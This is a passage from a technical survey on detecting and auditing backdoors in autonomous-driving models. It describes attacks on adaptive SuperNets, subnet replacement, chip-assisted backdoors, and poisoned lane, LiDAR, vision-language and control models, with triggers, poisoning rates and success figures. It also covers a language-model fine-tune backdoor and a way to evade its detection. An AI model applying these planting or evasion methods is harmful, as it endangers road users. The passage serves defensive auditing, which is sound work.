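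The method generally needs about 50 example models with the same architecture. Training 50 SuperNets would take almost as much computing time as training the 60 clean ones that BARBIE would need, and half of the 50 would need backdoors like the one the auditor hopes to find. Nobody has published such a collection for VillainNet.

### Larger models and unfamiliar models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when a reference set is available, and much less well on large, complex ones. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can be spread across many small changes instead of the larger changes to individual weights that a small network requires.

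They interpret this trend cautiously because a larger model also gives the detector more features to learn from, so the detector needs more examples, and because some architectures show a backdoor more clearly than others. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question-answering models and suggest that developers avoid models with much more capacity than the task requires. Smaller driving models may therefore be easier to check.

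A detector that learns from examples can also overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In one test for this, the TrojAI evaluators ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the others. Another team's detectors generalized better with each successive round.

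The evaluators compared the February detectors' results on the practice models and on two hidden sets. Several early entries from one team did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later entry did worse on the practice models but better on the hidden ones, and well enough to meet the round's target. The entries were not limited to weight analysis, but a method that learns everything from example models seems especially likely to have this problem. An auditor should test such a detector on models from a different source before relying on it.

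### Reading only the final layer

The final layer of an image classifier has a separate set of weights and a bias for each class, which determine that class's score. A backdoor has to give the attacker's class the highest score on any image with the trigger, so training tends to increase that class's weights or bias. One TrojAI team added up the weights for each class and looked for an unusually large sum.

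Yu and colleagues found that this sum is unreliable. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, for example, the bias had grown but the average weight had not. Their method, DFBScanner, combines several such signs and compares them with a profile of clean models. In tests on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, it detected 97.2% of the backdoors, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

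If one model in 100 had a backdoor, about half of DFBScanner's alarms would be real, compared with one in seven for ODSCAN.

In the SuperNets that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked, width changes only the inside of each block, so all configurations probably share one final layer, and a single scan could cover them all. But VillainNet trains most configurations to classify triggered signs correctly through that same layer, which might weaken the backdoor's trace there. Testing this would take few resources.

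### Comparing an update with the previous version

A manufacturer that updates its own model can compare the new version with the previous one, which is a better reference than other people's models. Fine-tuning on harmless new data can change nearly all the weights, so finding differences between the two versions is not enough to reveal tampering. The manufacturer needs to determine whether the model changed more than it would have in a harmless update.

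*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST, which looks for tampering by comparing a model's old and new versions. MIST runs clean test images through both versions instead of reading their weights directly. For each class, it takes the sums that units in the last convolutional layer compute before the activation function φ and turns them into a histogram called a spectrum. The distance between the old and new spectra shows how much the model's handling of that class has changed.

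To learn what is normal, the owner splits the trusted training data in half 15 times. Each time, the owner trains a model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and measures the spectral distance for every class. MIST then scores a real update by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where *x* lists the update's distances, μ is their average in the harmless updates, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. If the distances vary independently, D² is the sum of squared numbers of standard deviations.

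Suppose harmless updates move the "stop" spectrum by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the "yield" spectrum by 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A new update moves them by 0.20 and 0.15, which are 5 and 1 standard deviations above average. D² is therefore 25 + 1 = 26. This exceeds MIST's threshold for two classes, 13.8, so MIST raises an alarm.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 classifiers with eight attacks, including patches, blended patterns, reflections and warped images. For each attack and dataset, they used ten backdoored and ten clean updates. The table gives the share of updates that MIST classified correctly.

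| Dataset | After one update | With an extra clean update first |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 93% |
| House numbers | 95% | 88% |
| German road signs | 100% | 90% |
| Faces | 86% | 85% |
| Average | 95% | 89% |

The best of three rival detectors averaged 75%, but the rivals did not have a clean earlier version to compare with.

MIST gave no false alarms after one update. After the extra clean update, it still caught every backdoored road-sign model but wrongly flagged two of the ten clean ones, although the threshold is meant to allow one false alarm in 1,000. With 43 sign classes, Σ also contains 946 separate values, which MIST can only estimate roughly from just fifteen practice updates. Pasini and colleagues suggest measuring normal change again once new clean data are available.

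This approach suits vehicles because manufacturers send them software updates repeatedly and can hold an update back until a check is complete. The owner needs:

- a first version that is known to be clean, together with its training data
- a clean test set and a small vetted sample of the new data
- enough computing power to train and fine-tune 15 models

For a SuperNet that takes 1,000 GPU hours to train, the practice runs would take at least 15,000. A buyer who receives only the finished model cannot use MIST. If the first version already had a backdoor, the backdoor would be in both of the versions being compared and might not show up as a change.

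MIST may also miss a narrow planted path, because one channel out of 512 supplies only 0.2% of the values in the histogram. Pasini and colleagues did not test MIST on subnet replacement or VillainNet.

In language models, the difference in weights between two versions can reveal part of the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change in early layers acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, compared with harmless updates. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked item was part of the trigger phrase. An attacker could defeat this measurement by training the model to avoid it, without weakening the backdoor. Image models have no vocabulary to rank, so an auditor could not identify a sign classifier's trigger sticker in the same way.

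### Searching for an isolated path

Subnet replacement, the attack that overwrites a narrow path in a fixed model, leaves a more distinctive pattern. Qi and colleagues set the weights between the planted path and its neighbouring channels to zero, so that neither disturbs the other. The table shows this for an invented four-channel layer in which channel 3 is planted.

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
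|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
| To 2 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.02 |
| To 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| To 4 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.15 |

The zeros form a cross, with one nonzero weight where its arms meet. In a real layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, a one-channel path would leave 9,198 zeros among about 2.4 million weights. Ordinary training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, let alone thousands in this arrangement, so a simple program could probably find the cross in seconds. This method is inferred from the attack's design and has not been tested.

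Harmless models can contain many zeros too. Pruning sets weights to zero, and storing weights at low precision rounds small ones to zero. Some compact designs, including MobileNet, also have layers that keep channels separate on purpose. But a pruned channel usually has no working connections left, while a planted path must connect the input to the output. The auditor should therefore look for an isolated chain that runs through every layer and ends at one class.

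Such a chain would be strong evidence of tampering, but its absence would prove little, because an attacker who expects the search could disguise the zeros. In Khilar's experiments, a rule based on weight changes of exactly zero failed for this reason.

### What a file check proves

An auditor who has the approved file can check the copy in the car by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who approved the file.

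| Check | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored file | The file is identical to the approved one | A backdoor in the approved file, or changes in memory |
| Signature on the stored file | Someone with the developer's key approved the file | The same, plus a stolen key or a malicious insider |
| Hash of the weights in memory | The weights were correct at that moment | A backdoor in the approved file, or later changes |

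A file check would stop an attacker from overwriting a path in the stored file, although Qi and colleagues say developers seldom take such checks seriously. They also showed that malware on both Windows and Linux can alter the weights while a program loads them, which leaves the file on disk unchanged, so its hash still matches. An earlier version of the work, *Subnet Replacement* (2021), points out that checks before deployment cannot catch weights that change in memory afterwards.

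Checking weights in memory is harder than checking a file. The car's computer may convert the weights to another format when it loads them, so the auditor needs a hash of the converted weights. The program that calculates the hash must also be protected from the malware. In an adaptive model, the developer should also sign the scheduler, because changing when each configuration runs can change the model's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

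### When half of the backdoor is in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. The altered weights make the trigger recognisable, but only the chip changes the correct answer to the attacker's. An auditor who has only the weights therefore can't examine the part of the attack that changes the output.

According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version of the attack succeeded on every triggered image when the altered model ran on the malicious chip. Without the chip, the model misclassified less than 1% of those images, so even an auditor who knew the trigger would see it classify nearly all of them correctly. Neither Neural Cleanse nor MNTD, a detector that learns from example models, found anything.

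A hash of the weights does not rule out tampering, because the chip's manufacturer could receive a clean model and alter it before installing it. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify the weights on the returned hardware. The attack applies to custom chips, not general-purpose processors, so an auditor should ask which chip the car uses and who designed and made it.

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine inspection of the finished chip with monitoring of the model while it runs. After an accident, investigators could also run recorded images through the approved weights on a trusted computer. If the result was "stop" but the car's chip had output "speed limit", they would know to examine the chip and the weights loaded on it.

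## What has been shown on driving models themselves?

Most results so far come from single-image classifiers. Researchers have also planted backdoors in lane detectors, LiDAR object detectors, models that describe traffic scenes in words, and software that plans and steers. These attacks all poison the data used to train a model or tune a controller, and none confines the backdoor to a chosen subnetwork. They suggest what a backdoor could do to a car, but one confined to a subnetwork might not work as well in the same models.

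A wrong output in a single frame may not change how the car drives. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures 90 frames in the three seconds before a car reaches a sign, and tracking software combines detections from many frames. The most informative experiments are therefore closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs move a real or simulated vehicle and so affect what the model sees next, but most experiments on perception don't include them.

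### Lane detection

Xingshuo Han and colleagues published the first physical backdoor attack on lane detectors in 2022. The trigger was an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, and they tested the attack on public datasets and physical vehicles. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues object that the scenes in that work were static, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform in moving traffic.

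Their own attack, DBALD, uses an image generator to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road in 10% of the training images. The altered labels make the lanes disappear, rotate by 9 degrees or move 60 pixels to the side. The table gives the results for the sideways shift on four lane-detection models. Here the ASR is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them.

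| Lane detector | Clean accuracy after the attack, city streets | ASR, city streets | ASR, highways |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 74.2% | 74.2% | 91.6% |
| ADNet | 82.4% | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| SCNN | 68.8% | 68.7% | 91.3% |
| RESA | 77.4% | 76.9% | 94.3% |

In three of the four detectors, the ASR on city streets nearly equals clean accuracy, even though it looks modest. With the trigger present, these detectors place the false lanes about as precisely as they place the real ones without it. Clean accuracy on city streets fell by only 0.8 to 3.1 points.

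Liao and colleagues also took 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack success rate for LaneATT was 57%. The test used photographs, so it does not show whether a car would have left its lane. A car that takes its lanes from a stored map, as Autoware does, would be less exposed.

This backdoor may share units with normal lane detection, since pruning LaneATT reduced both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Removing 200 units lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 69.3% and the ASR from 74.2% to 62.4%. Removing 300 lowered them to 53.7% and 42.6%. Retraining on clean images for 50 rounds reduced the ASR only to 63.7%.

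### LiDAR object detection

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a detector to miss any car with a certain object on its roof. The object adds a cluster of points to the LiDAR scan, and the poisoned training scans have no label for the car carrying it.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues replaced the bulky object with a small reflective plate that looks like a window sticker. They argue that many earlier triggers work poorly on the road because their designers ignored how materials reflect laser light.

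*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) poisons a detector's training data but leaves all labels correct, so checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal the attack. It adds a ball of points to a few cars in the training scans, and the detector learns to associate the ball with cars. When the same ball appears on a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector tends to report a car.

All three trained their detectors on KITTI, a public collection of driving data.

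| Study | Detector | Trigger | Poisoned scans | ASR | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PIXOR | Ball or bag on a car's roof | 14% | 92% digitally, 89–97% on the road (car missed) | Digital, and a real car with a LiDAR |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | VoxelNet, SECOND, PointPillars | Reflective plate on the rear window | A small share | 90–94% (box shrinks) | About 500 real recordings |
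| Parsons and Li | PointPillars | Ball of added points | 0.5% | 73% (person or cyclist becomes a car) | Digital |

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to real driving. They mounted a LiDAR on a real car and drove it from 30 metres to 5 metres away from a sedan with a cargo bag on its roof. The detector missed the sedan in 96% of the 187 scans taken as the car approached. But it did find the sedan in about seven scans, and the experiment didn't measure braking. A tracker might have picked up the sedan in time if those detections came in a row, or discarded them as noise if they were scattered.

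For attacks that use the reflective plate to shrink the box around a car, Chaturvedi and colleagues define the ASR as the proportion by which the box gets smaller. An ASR of 94% therefore means that the box shrank by 94%, not that the detector missed 94% of cars. A planner might still brake for a tiny box in the right place. When the aim was to make the car disappear, the ASR was 95% in VoxelNet.

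They also attacked MVX-Net, which combines LiDAR with camera images, and reached an ASR of 95.9%. They changed only the LiDAR data during training. A second sensor evidently offers little protection when one model learns to combine the two. Similar-looking paper stickers reached an ASR of only 46% to 51%, so material mattered a great deal in this test.

The evidence for the attack with correct labels is weaker. Parsons and Li compared their optimised ball with a random ball of the same size, using the random ball in both training and testing. The random ball made the detector classify 42% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars, and each ball disrupted at least 99% of the original detections. Much of this disruption may not come from a backdoor, because the balls are two metres across and contain 1,000 points, while a distant pedestrian produces very few. Testing an unpoisoned detector with the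 same balls would show how much of it does, but the main results do not include such a test.

On a second detector, SECOND, with 10% of the scans poisoned, the random ball produced a false car more often than the optimised one (57% against 48%). The optimised ball did so more often when only confident detections were counted (26% against 8%).

### Models that describe or predict the scene

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Some driving systems use one to describe the scene or recommend a manoeuvre. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) introduced a backdoor triggered by an everyday object. The model recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of cases when a red balloon was in view, and in 0.3% of cases on real-world data without the trigger.

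*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a two-part trigger: graffiti in the image and an expression in another language in the text. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack on DriveVLM-Large had an average attack success rate of 90% and no false activations. A tester who had the graffiti but not the expression would see normal answers. VillainNet also needs two conditions, but one is the running configuration. In this attack both are in the input, so testing other configurations would not help detect the backdoor.

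A backdoor can also slow a model down without changing its conclusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections of cars, people, birds and other objects to the front camera image in 10% of the training examples. The models learned to begin their answers about such images with an irrelevant story or a message about updates. The researchers tested the attack digitally on DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about driving scenes. The attack success rate depended heavily on the reflected object and the added text, ranging from 0% to 46% in Qwen2-VL and from 13% to 43% in LLaMA-Adapter.

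In one of these attacks on LLaMA-Adapter, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model produced 50 words a second, the extra 52 would take about a second, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres. But the normal answer would already take 3.5 seconds, so no sensible design would make emergency braking wait for it. The attack matters more for slower decisions, such as choosing a lane. An accuracy test alone could miss this backdoor, so an auditor should also record the length and timing of answers.

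In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a traffic scene. A separate action module uses the prediction to choose the car's path. In 5% of the training clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames but left the next four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish.

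On recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the rider disappeared from the predicted video in 92.5% of cases. In 86.2%, the rider disappeared and the action module chose to keep going when it should have slowed down or stopped. The action module had learned only from clean trajectories, so an auditor who examined only that module would find nothing wrong. The module made these choices on recorded video. On the road, the car would receive new frames of the approaching rider several times a second, and the backdoor would have to work on nearly all of them to cause a collision.

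### Planning and control

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movement of other cars as a trigger. They attacked agents that learn to drive from recorded trips and rewards by poisoning 10% of the trips. The agent suddenly turns left when two cars pass it in a certain way. They ran closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table shows how often one type of agent failed to reach its destination. Each figure is based on 100 drives.

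| Difficulty | Clean agent | Two cars pass together: without → with trigger | One brakes, one overtakes: without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 90% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% → 100% | 34% → 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% → 100% | 21% → 56% |

The backdoor clearly changed the outcome of the drive in some agents, but not in all of them. An agent that had learned by imitation failed on 35% of difficult drives without the trigger and 31% with it. The agents received a summary of their surroundings directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors from a real perception system.

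Traffic that resembled the trigger could set off the backdoor too. For example, an agent might still turn left when only one car passed. In tests with similar manoeuvres, agents failed on 78% to 100% of drives. When the attackers had included such manoeuvres in training with the correct response, agents failed on 0% to 13%. An auditor who simulates many kinds of overtaking might therefore find a backdoor that was trained without these examples, even without knowing the exact trigger.

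Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the agent brake, but had no effect when it made the agent turn. The second defence, which limited the influence of individual training examples and added noise, did not reduce failures in either case.

In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked two classical designs, PID and LQR, for the controllers that turn a planned path into steering, throttle and brakes. Both are short formulas with a few numbers that engineers often tune on recorded data. By altering some of that data, the attacker makes the controller overreact to a particular rhythm, such as a car ahead repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

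In the CARLA simulator, a car with cruise control followed a second car, which followed the attacker's. At accelerations of up to 3 m/s², the attacker's manoeuvre caused a crash in 33% of runs with the altered PID controller and 78% with the altered LQR controller. Harder acceleration caused a crash in every run. Clean controllers never crashed under the same manoeuvres, which is strong evidence that the altered tuning caused the crashes. In laboratory tests with small robots, the gentlest manoeuvre caused a crash in 50% of runs and the others in 100%, while clean controllers again never crashed.

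In a lane-keeping test, patches on the road created the rhythm. The car with a backdoored PID controller crossed the lane boundary by 62% of its own width, and the car with a backdoored LQR controller crossed it by 43%. Cars with clean controllers only touched the line.

These are the clearest results on moving vehicles, but a PID controller has three adjustable numbers and no subnetworks, and it calls for a different audit. A tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash in 60 runs, because it always selected manoeuvres meant to bring the cars closer together, and this attack works only if the gap first grows. An auditor could instead calculate how strongly the controlled car amplifies oscillations at each frequency. For the backdoored LQR cruise control, the peak was 14.3 decibels, which means an oscillation at that frequency grows about fivefold. Burbano and colleagues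 propose tuning LQR controllers to keep this peak below a chosen limit, which works as long as the changes to the data stay within a known size.

### Checking each input while the car drives

The scanners in earlier sections have to find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. A run-time check starts with more information, because the attacker has to put the trigger in front of the sensors to activate the backdoor. BaDExpert, which compares a model with two retrained copies, is one such check.

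STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues published in 2019, needs only one model. It blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. A stop sign blended with other signs should give varied and uncertain answers. If a strong trigger is present, the answer tends to stay the same. STRIP measures the uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

where y_i is the probability that the model gives to class *i*, and averages it over the blends. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.49, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.16. An unusually low average raises an alarm. The threshold comes from clean pictures, typically set so that 1% of them cause a false alarm. In tests by Gao and colleagues on road signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, STRIP separated clean and triggered pictures without errors.

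STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any picture. If a sticker triggers the backdoor only on stop signs, blending a stop sign with other signs can keep the backdoor from activating, and the model's predictions then vary as they would for a clean picture.

STRIP has had only partial success against subnet replacement, which overwrites a narrow path in a fixed model. This is probably because blending weakens the trigger, so detection would depend on how exactly the path has to match its trigger. Suppose the planted path adds 20 to the score for "speed limit" when the full sticker is present, but nothing when the sticker has half its normal contrast. The blends then give varied answers and STRIP accepts the picture. If the path still responds to the faded sticker, every blend gives "speed limit" and STRIP flags the picture.

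STRIP also checks a single label for the whole image, while an object detector returns many boxes. If a trigger makes the detector miss a car, STRIP has no label to check for that car. Hangtao Zhang and colleagues designed TRACE, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, to address this problem. It alters the background in some copies of an image and the foreground in others, then measures how much the detection confidence varies.

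TRACE measures how steady a model's detections are when the background or foreground changes, and it needs no access to the weights. Detections caused by a trigger stay unusually steady when the background changes, because the trigger influences the model more than the rest of the scene does. When the foreground changes, clean detections are steadier than triggered ones. In reported results, TRACE improves ROC-AUC by 30% over earlier defences.

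Module inconsistency analysis, by Xianda Zhang and Siyuan Liang (2024), compares the two stages of a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions that probably contain an object, and the second assigns a class to each. If the first stage proposes a region with high confidence but the second classifies it as background, one of them may contain a backdoor. Zhang and Liang then reset the suspicious stage and retrain the model on a small clean dataset. They report that this removes much more of the backdoor than ordinary retraining and lowers accuracy on clean data by less than 4%.

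This comparison suits a trigger that affects only one stage. If both stages learn to miss a car, their outputs match and the inconsistency disappears. PointPillars and SECOND, two of the LiDAR detectors attacked above, have a single stage, so the method would need changes to work on them.

Other checks look for signs of editing in the image. Liao and colleagues ran three such detectors on the images from their lane attack. The best one flagged 2.7% of the altered city images, compared with 59% for an earlier attack that scattered mud-like spots over the road. These tools are a poor fit for run-time use because a physical cone on the road leaves no trace of editing in the image.

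Parsons and Li discuss possible defences for LiDAR scans without testing them. Filters that remove unusual clusters of points might remove a trigger, but would also remove some of the few points that come from a distant pedestrian. Many of these filters were built for single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has around 100,000. An alarm for very bright reflections would go off at ordinary traffic signs.

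### How much time does a check have?

Many LiDARs complete ten scans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The table gives illustrative estimates of how long different checks would take if an object detector took 30 milliseconds per scan and the computer ran the model's passes one after another. The first three methods would need adapting to LiDAR.

| Check | Passes per scan | Time per scan |
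|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two stages in one detector | 1 | Slightly over 30 ms |
| Original model and two retrained copies, as in BaDExpert | 3 | 90 ms |
| Ten altered versions, as in STRIP or TRACE | 11 | 330 ms |
| No check | 1 | 30 ms |

Processing the original and ten altered versions would take 330 milliseconds, more than three times the available time, and a car at 72 km/h travels 6.6 metres in that time. A graphics processor can handle several versions at once, but the car's other models also have to run on it. A small sign classifier that takes 2 milliseconds per pass would finish all eleven passes in 22 milliseconds, well within the available time.

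The system does not have to check every frame. At 50 km/h, a sign first visible from 50 metres away stays in view for 3.6 seconds, or 108 camera frames. Checking five of those frames would take far less computation than checking all of them, and a trigger probably has to work in many frames to change how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle suddenly stops detecting a car 10 metres ahead, the system does not have that much time.

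False alarms also add up quickly. With ten scans a second and a false alarm rate of 1%, the car would receive one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 28 hours if errors in successive scans were independent. But successive scans show nearly the same scene, so their errors tend to occur together and the true interval would be much shorter. The developer has to measure this interval on continuous recordings, because a test on separate images cannot show how errors cluster.

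### Run-time checks and confined backdoors

Researchers have tested STRIP and BaDExpert against subnet replacement, which confines the backdoor to a subnetwork, but only in ordinary image classifiers. TRACE and module inconsistency analysis were developed for object detectors backdoored through poisoned training data. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to detect a confined backdoor in a lane detector, LiDAR detector or planner. The closest case is VillainNet's attack on road-sign classifiers, but there seem to be no published results from testing any of these run-time checks against it.

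In principle, a run-time check suits a SuperNet well because it examines whichever configuration is running, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker targeted. STRIP has a reasonable chance of detecting the backdoor in VillainNet's target configuration, which resembles an ordinary poisoned model. As with activation baselines, each configuration would need its own threshold, because a small configuration's predictions on blended clean inputs may be less certain than a large one's.

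Time is the main obstacle. Ten extra passes could use up all the time the scheduler saved by choosing a small configuration. Each pass takes more computation in a larger configuration, and in the compact SuperNet that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked, the largest needs 3.6 times as much as the smallest. A developer using such a check therefore has to include its running time in the scheduler's time budget from the start.

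## How could an adaptive driving model be audited?

Nobody has published a tested procedure for finding a backdoor in one configuration of a SuperNet. Oygenblik and colleagues, who developed VillainNet, offer no defence against it and call on other researchers to develop one. The evidence on schedulers, scanners and run-time checks suggests four steps:

1. List every configuration that the scheduler can select, and block all others.
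2. Scan each configuration on the list.
3. Run the same pictures through several configurations and investigate disagreements.
4. On the road, log which configuration is running and compare what the camera and LiDAR detect.

Parts of this rest on published results, but the procedure as a whole is an untested proposal.

### Listing the configurations

The auditor starts with the scheduler's code. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, an attacker can learn the selection rules by finding the line that activates a configuration and working backwards to the conditions that must hold for the program to reach it. An auditor can do the same, more easily if they have the source code.

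*SuperServe* (Khare, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes one scheduler in detail. The system runs a SuperNet on a group of GPUs and answers requests to classify images. Before the system goes into service, a search of at most two minutes picks about 1,000 of roughly 10^19 configurations, choosing those with the best accuracy for their speed. The system then measures their running times and groups them by speed. The scheduler checks how much time remains for the most urgent request and chooses from the slowest group that can still meet the deadline. With 26 milliseconds left and groups 5 milliseconds wide, for example, it would choose a configuration that takes 20 to 25 milliseconds.

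A car could probably use far fewer than 1,000 configurations. Those Khare and colleagues used were between 73% and 80% accurate on ImageNet. Twelve configurations spaced evenly over that range would be about 0.6 percentage points apart, so a scheduler limited to them would seldom lose more accuracy than that. However, SuperServe is a general server that its developers tested on artificial request traffic and cloud-computing records, so the requirements for a car's scheduler may differ.

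The list has to include configurations that run only in unusual conditions. In one experiment, Khare and colleagues shut down a GPU every 12 seconds, and the scheduler moved to less accurate configurations to keep up. A car's scheduler might likewise reserve some configurations for a hardware fault or a crowded junction. These would rarely run during test drives, so the auditor should take the list from the code and use recorded drives only to check it.

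The model's files may contain a second list of configurations. Many networks rescale activations using a stored mean and variance, and the right values differ between configurations. With the wrong values, accuracy in SuperServe fell to as low as 10%, so the system stores separate values for each configuration under an identification number. If a car's software does the same, the auditor can compare this table with the scheduler's list and ask about any differences. The auditor can also recalculate the values from clean pictures, which is worthwhile because a change to one entry would affect only one configuration.

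Taking a configuration off the scheduler's list does not delete it. *Subgraph Stationary Hardware-Software Inference Co-Design* (Behnam, Tong et al., 2023) explains that the largest configuration's weights contain those of all the others. The code that activates configurations should therefore reject any that are not on a signed, approved list and switch to one that is. The developer can also delete any weights that no approved configuration uses. These measures give the auditor a fixed number of configurations to examine, but they do not remove a backdoor from an approved configuration or stop an insider from adding the target configuration to the approved list.

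### Scanning each configuration

The auditor then treats each approved configuration as a separate model. Fast checks of the weights can come first, followed by trigger inversion, which takes longer but also produces a candidate trigger. Using both is useful because they fail in different circumstances. Reese and colleagues similarly advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checks on a model's origin, input filters and monitoring while it runs.

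If the target configuration is on the approved list, a full scan includes it, so the auditor does not have to rely on finding a weaker backdoor in another configuration. The auditor can then try any candidate trigger on every approved configuration.

Before relying on a scanner, auditors should test whether it can detect this kind of backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues promised to release their code and backdoored models, which auditors could use for this test. A manufacturer could also ask a separate team to plant a harmless backdoor in one configuration of a copy of the model, without telling the auditors which one. If the auditors miss it, a clean result on the real model is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

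### Comparing configurations on the same pictures

A confined backdoor leaves most configurations working correctly, so an auditor can check the configurations against each other. In one attack, for example, the backdoored medium configuration disagreed with the smallest one on at least 87% of triggered road signs. This comparison doesn't require labels, access to the weights or a clean reference model.

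Configurations also disagree because of ordinary errors. If one is 95% accurate and another 96%, they disagree on at least 1% of signs, and on as many as 9% if they never misclassify the same sign. At 73% and 80%, the lowest and highest accuracies in SuperServe, the range is 7% to 47%. The auditor therefore has to look at the pattern of disagreements as well as their number.

Suppose an auditor runs 100,000 recorded signs through twelve configurations, and one configuration disagrees with the majority on 3,000 ordinary signs. A further 100 stop signs carry the attacker's sticker, and the backdoor works on 90 of them. These raise the total number of disagreements by only 3%, to 3,090. But 43 kinds of sign give 1,806 possible pairs of majority label and disputed label, so the ordinary disagreements average fewer than two per pair. Many of these will be between similar signs, such as "30" and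 "80". Ninety cases of "stop" against "speed limit 80" would stand out because the two signs look so different.

If the trigger worked on every kind of sign, the 90 cases would be spread over many pairs and harder to notice. Inversion scanners find that kind of trigger most easily, so the two steps partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

The more serious objection is that the pictures must contain the trigger, which ordinary test pictures rarely do. Before the car goes on sale, the comparison is therefore most useful with candidate triggers from the scans. Afterwards, the manufacturer can use recordings from the road and compare configurations on its own computers, without slowing the cars down. If one sign in a million carries the sticker, 1,000 cars that each record 1,000 signs a day would capture one such sign a day on average.

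The auditor should compare configurations that differ in structure as well as speed. In one of the ResNet attacks, the backdoor worked almost as well in the smallest configuration as in the target, so those two would have agreed on the wrong answer. Blocked configurations can also be used as references in the laboratory, since their weights are still in the original file. The comparison will miss a backdoor that ordinary poisoning has put in every configuration, because they will all agree.

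A car could also make this comparison while driving. SuperServe switches configurations in less than a millisecond because the weights are already in memory. In the compact SuperNet that Oygenblik and colleagues attacked, running the smallest configuration on every tenth frame would add about 3% to the largest configuration's computation. If only one configuration detected a stop sign, the car could slow down and check again. Nobody has tested how often ordinary disagreements would cause needless braking.

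### Logging configurations and comparing sensors

After an accident, investigators need to know which configuration the model was running. The log can be small, because a two-byte number can identify any of 65,536 configurations. Recording one number per frame at 30 frames a second takes about 0.2 megabytes an hour.

New UN rules on automated driving already require a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a correction to the draft that requires images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. At 30 frames a second, that would be 420 images. An investigator could run them through the logged configuration and eleven others in about 5,000 classifications. If only the logged configuration misread the sign, a backdoor confined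 to that configuration would be one possible explanation. The log would also show whether the scheduler had ever selected a blocked configuration.

Comparing the camera with LiDAR can provide a warning before an accident. If the LiDAR detects a truck-sized object and the camera model classifies the road as empty, the software can brake and save the data. This only works if the two sensors have separate models. To check the print on a sign, the software would have to compare the camera model's output with a stored map or with other cars' readings from the same place.

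*Cyber Sentinel*, a Virginia Tech project description, proposes a system that would compare detections with their surroundings, historical data and other sensors to expose a backdoor. It reports no results.

The auditor should calculate disagreements separately for each configuration. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Configuration | Share of driving time | Objects seen by LiDAR | Missed by camera | Missed per 10,000 |
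|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, used at high speed | 70% | 700,000 | 840 | 12 |
| Medium | 28% | 280,000 | 392 | 14 |
| Large, used in storms | 2% | 20,000 | 116 | 58 |

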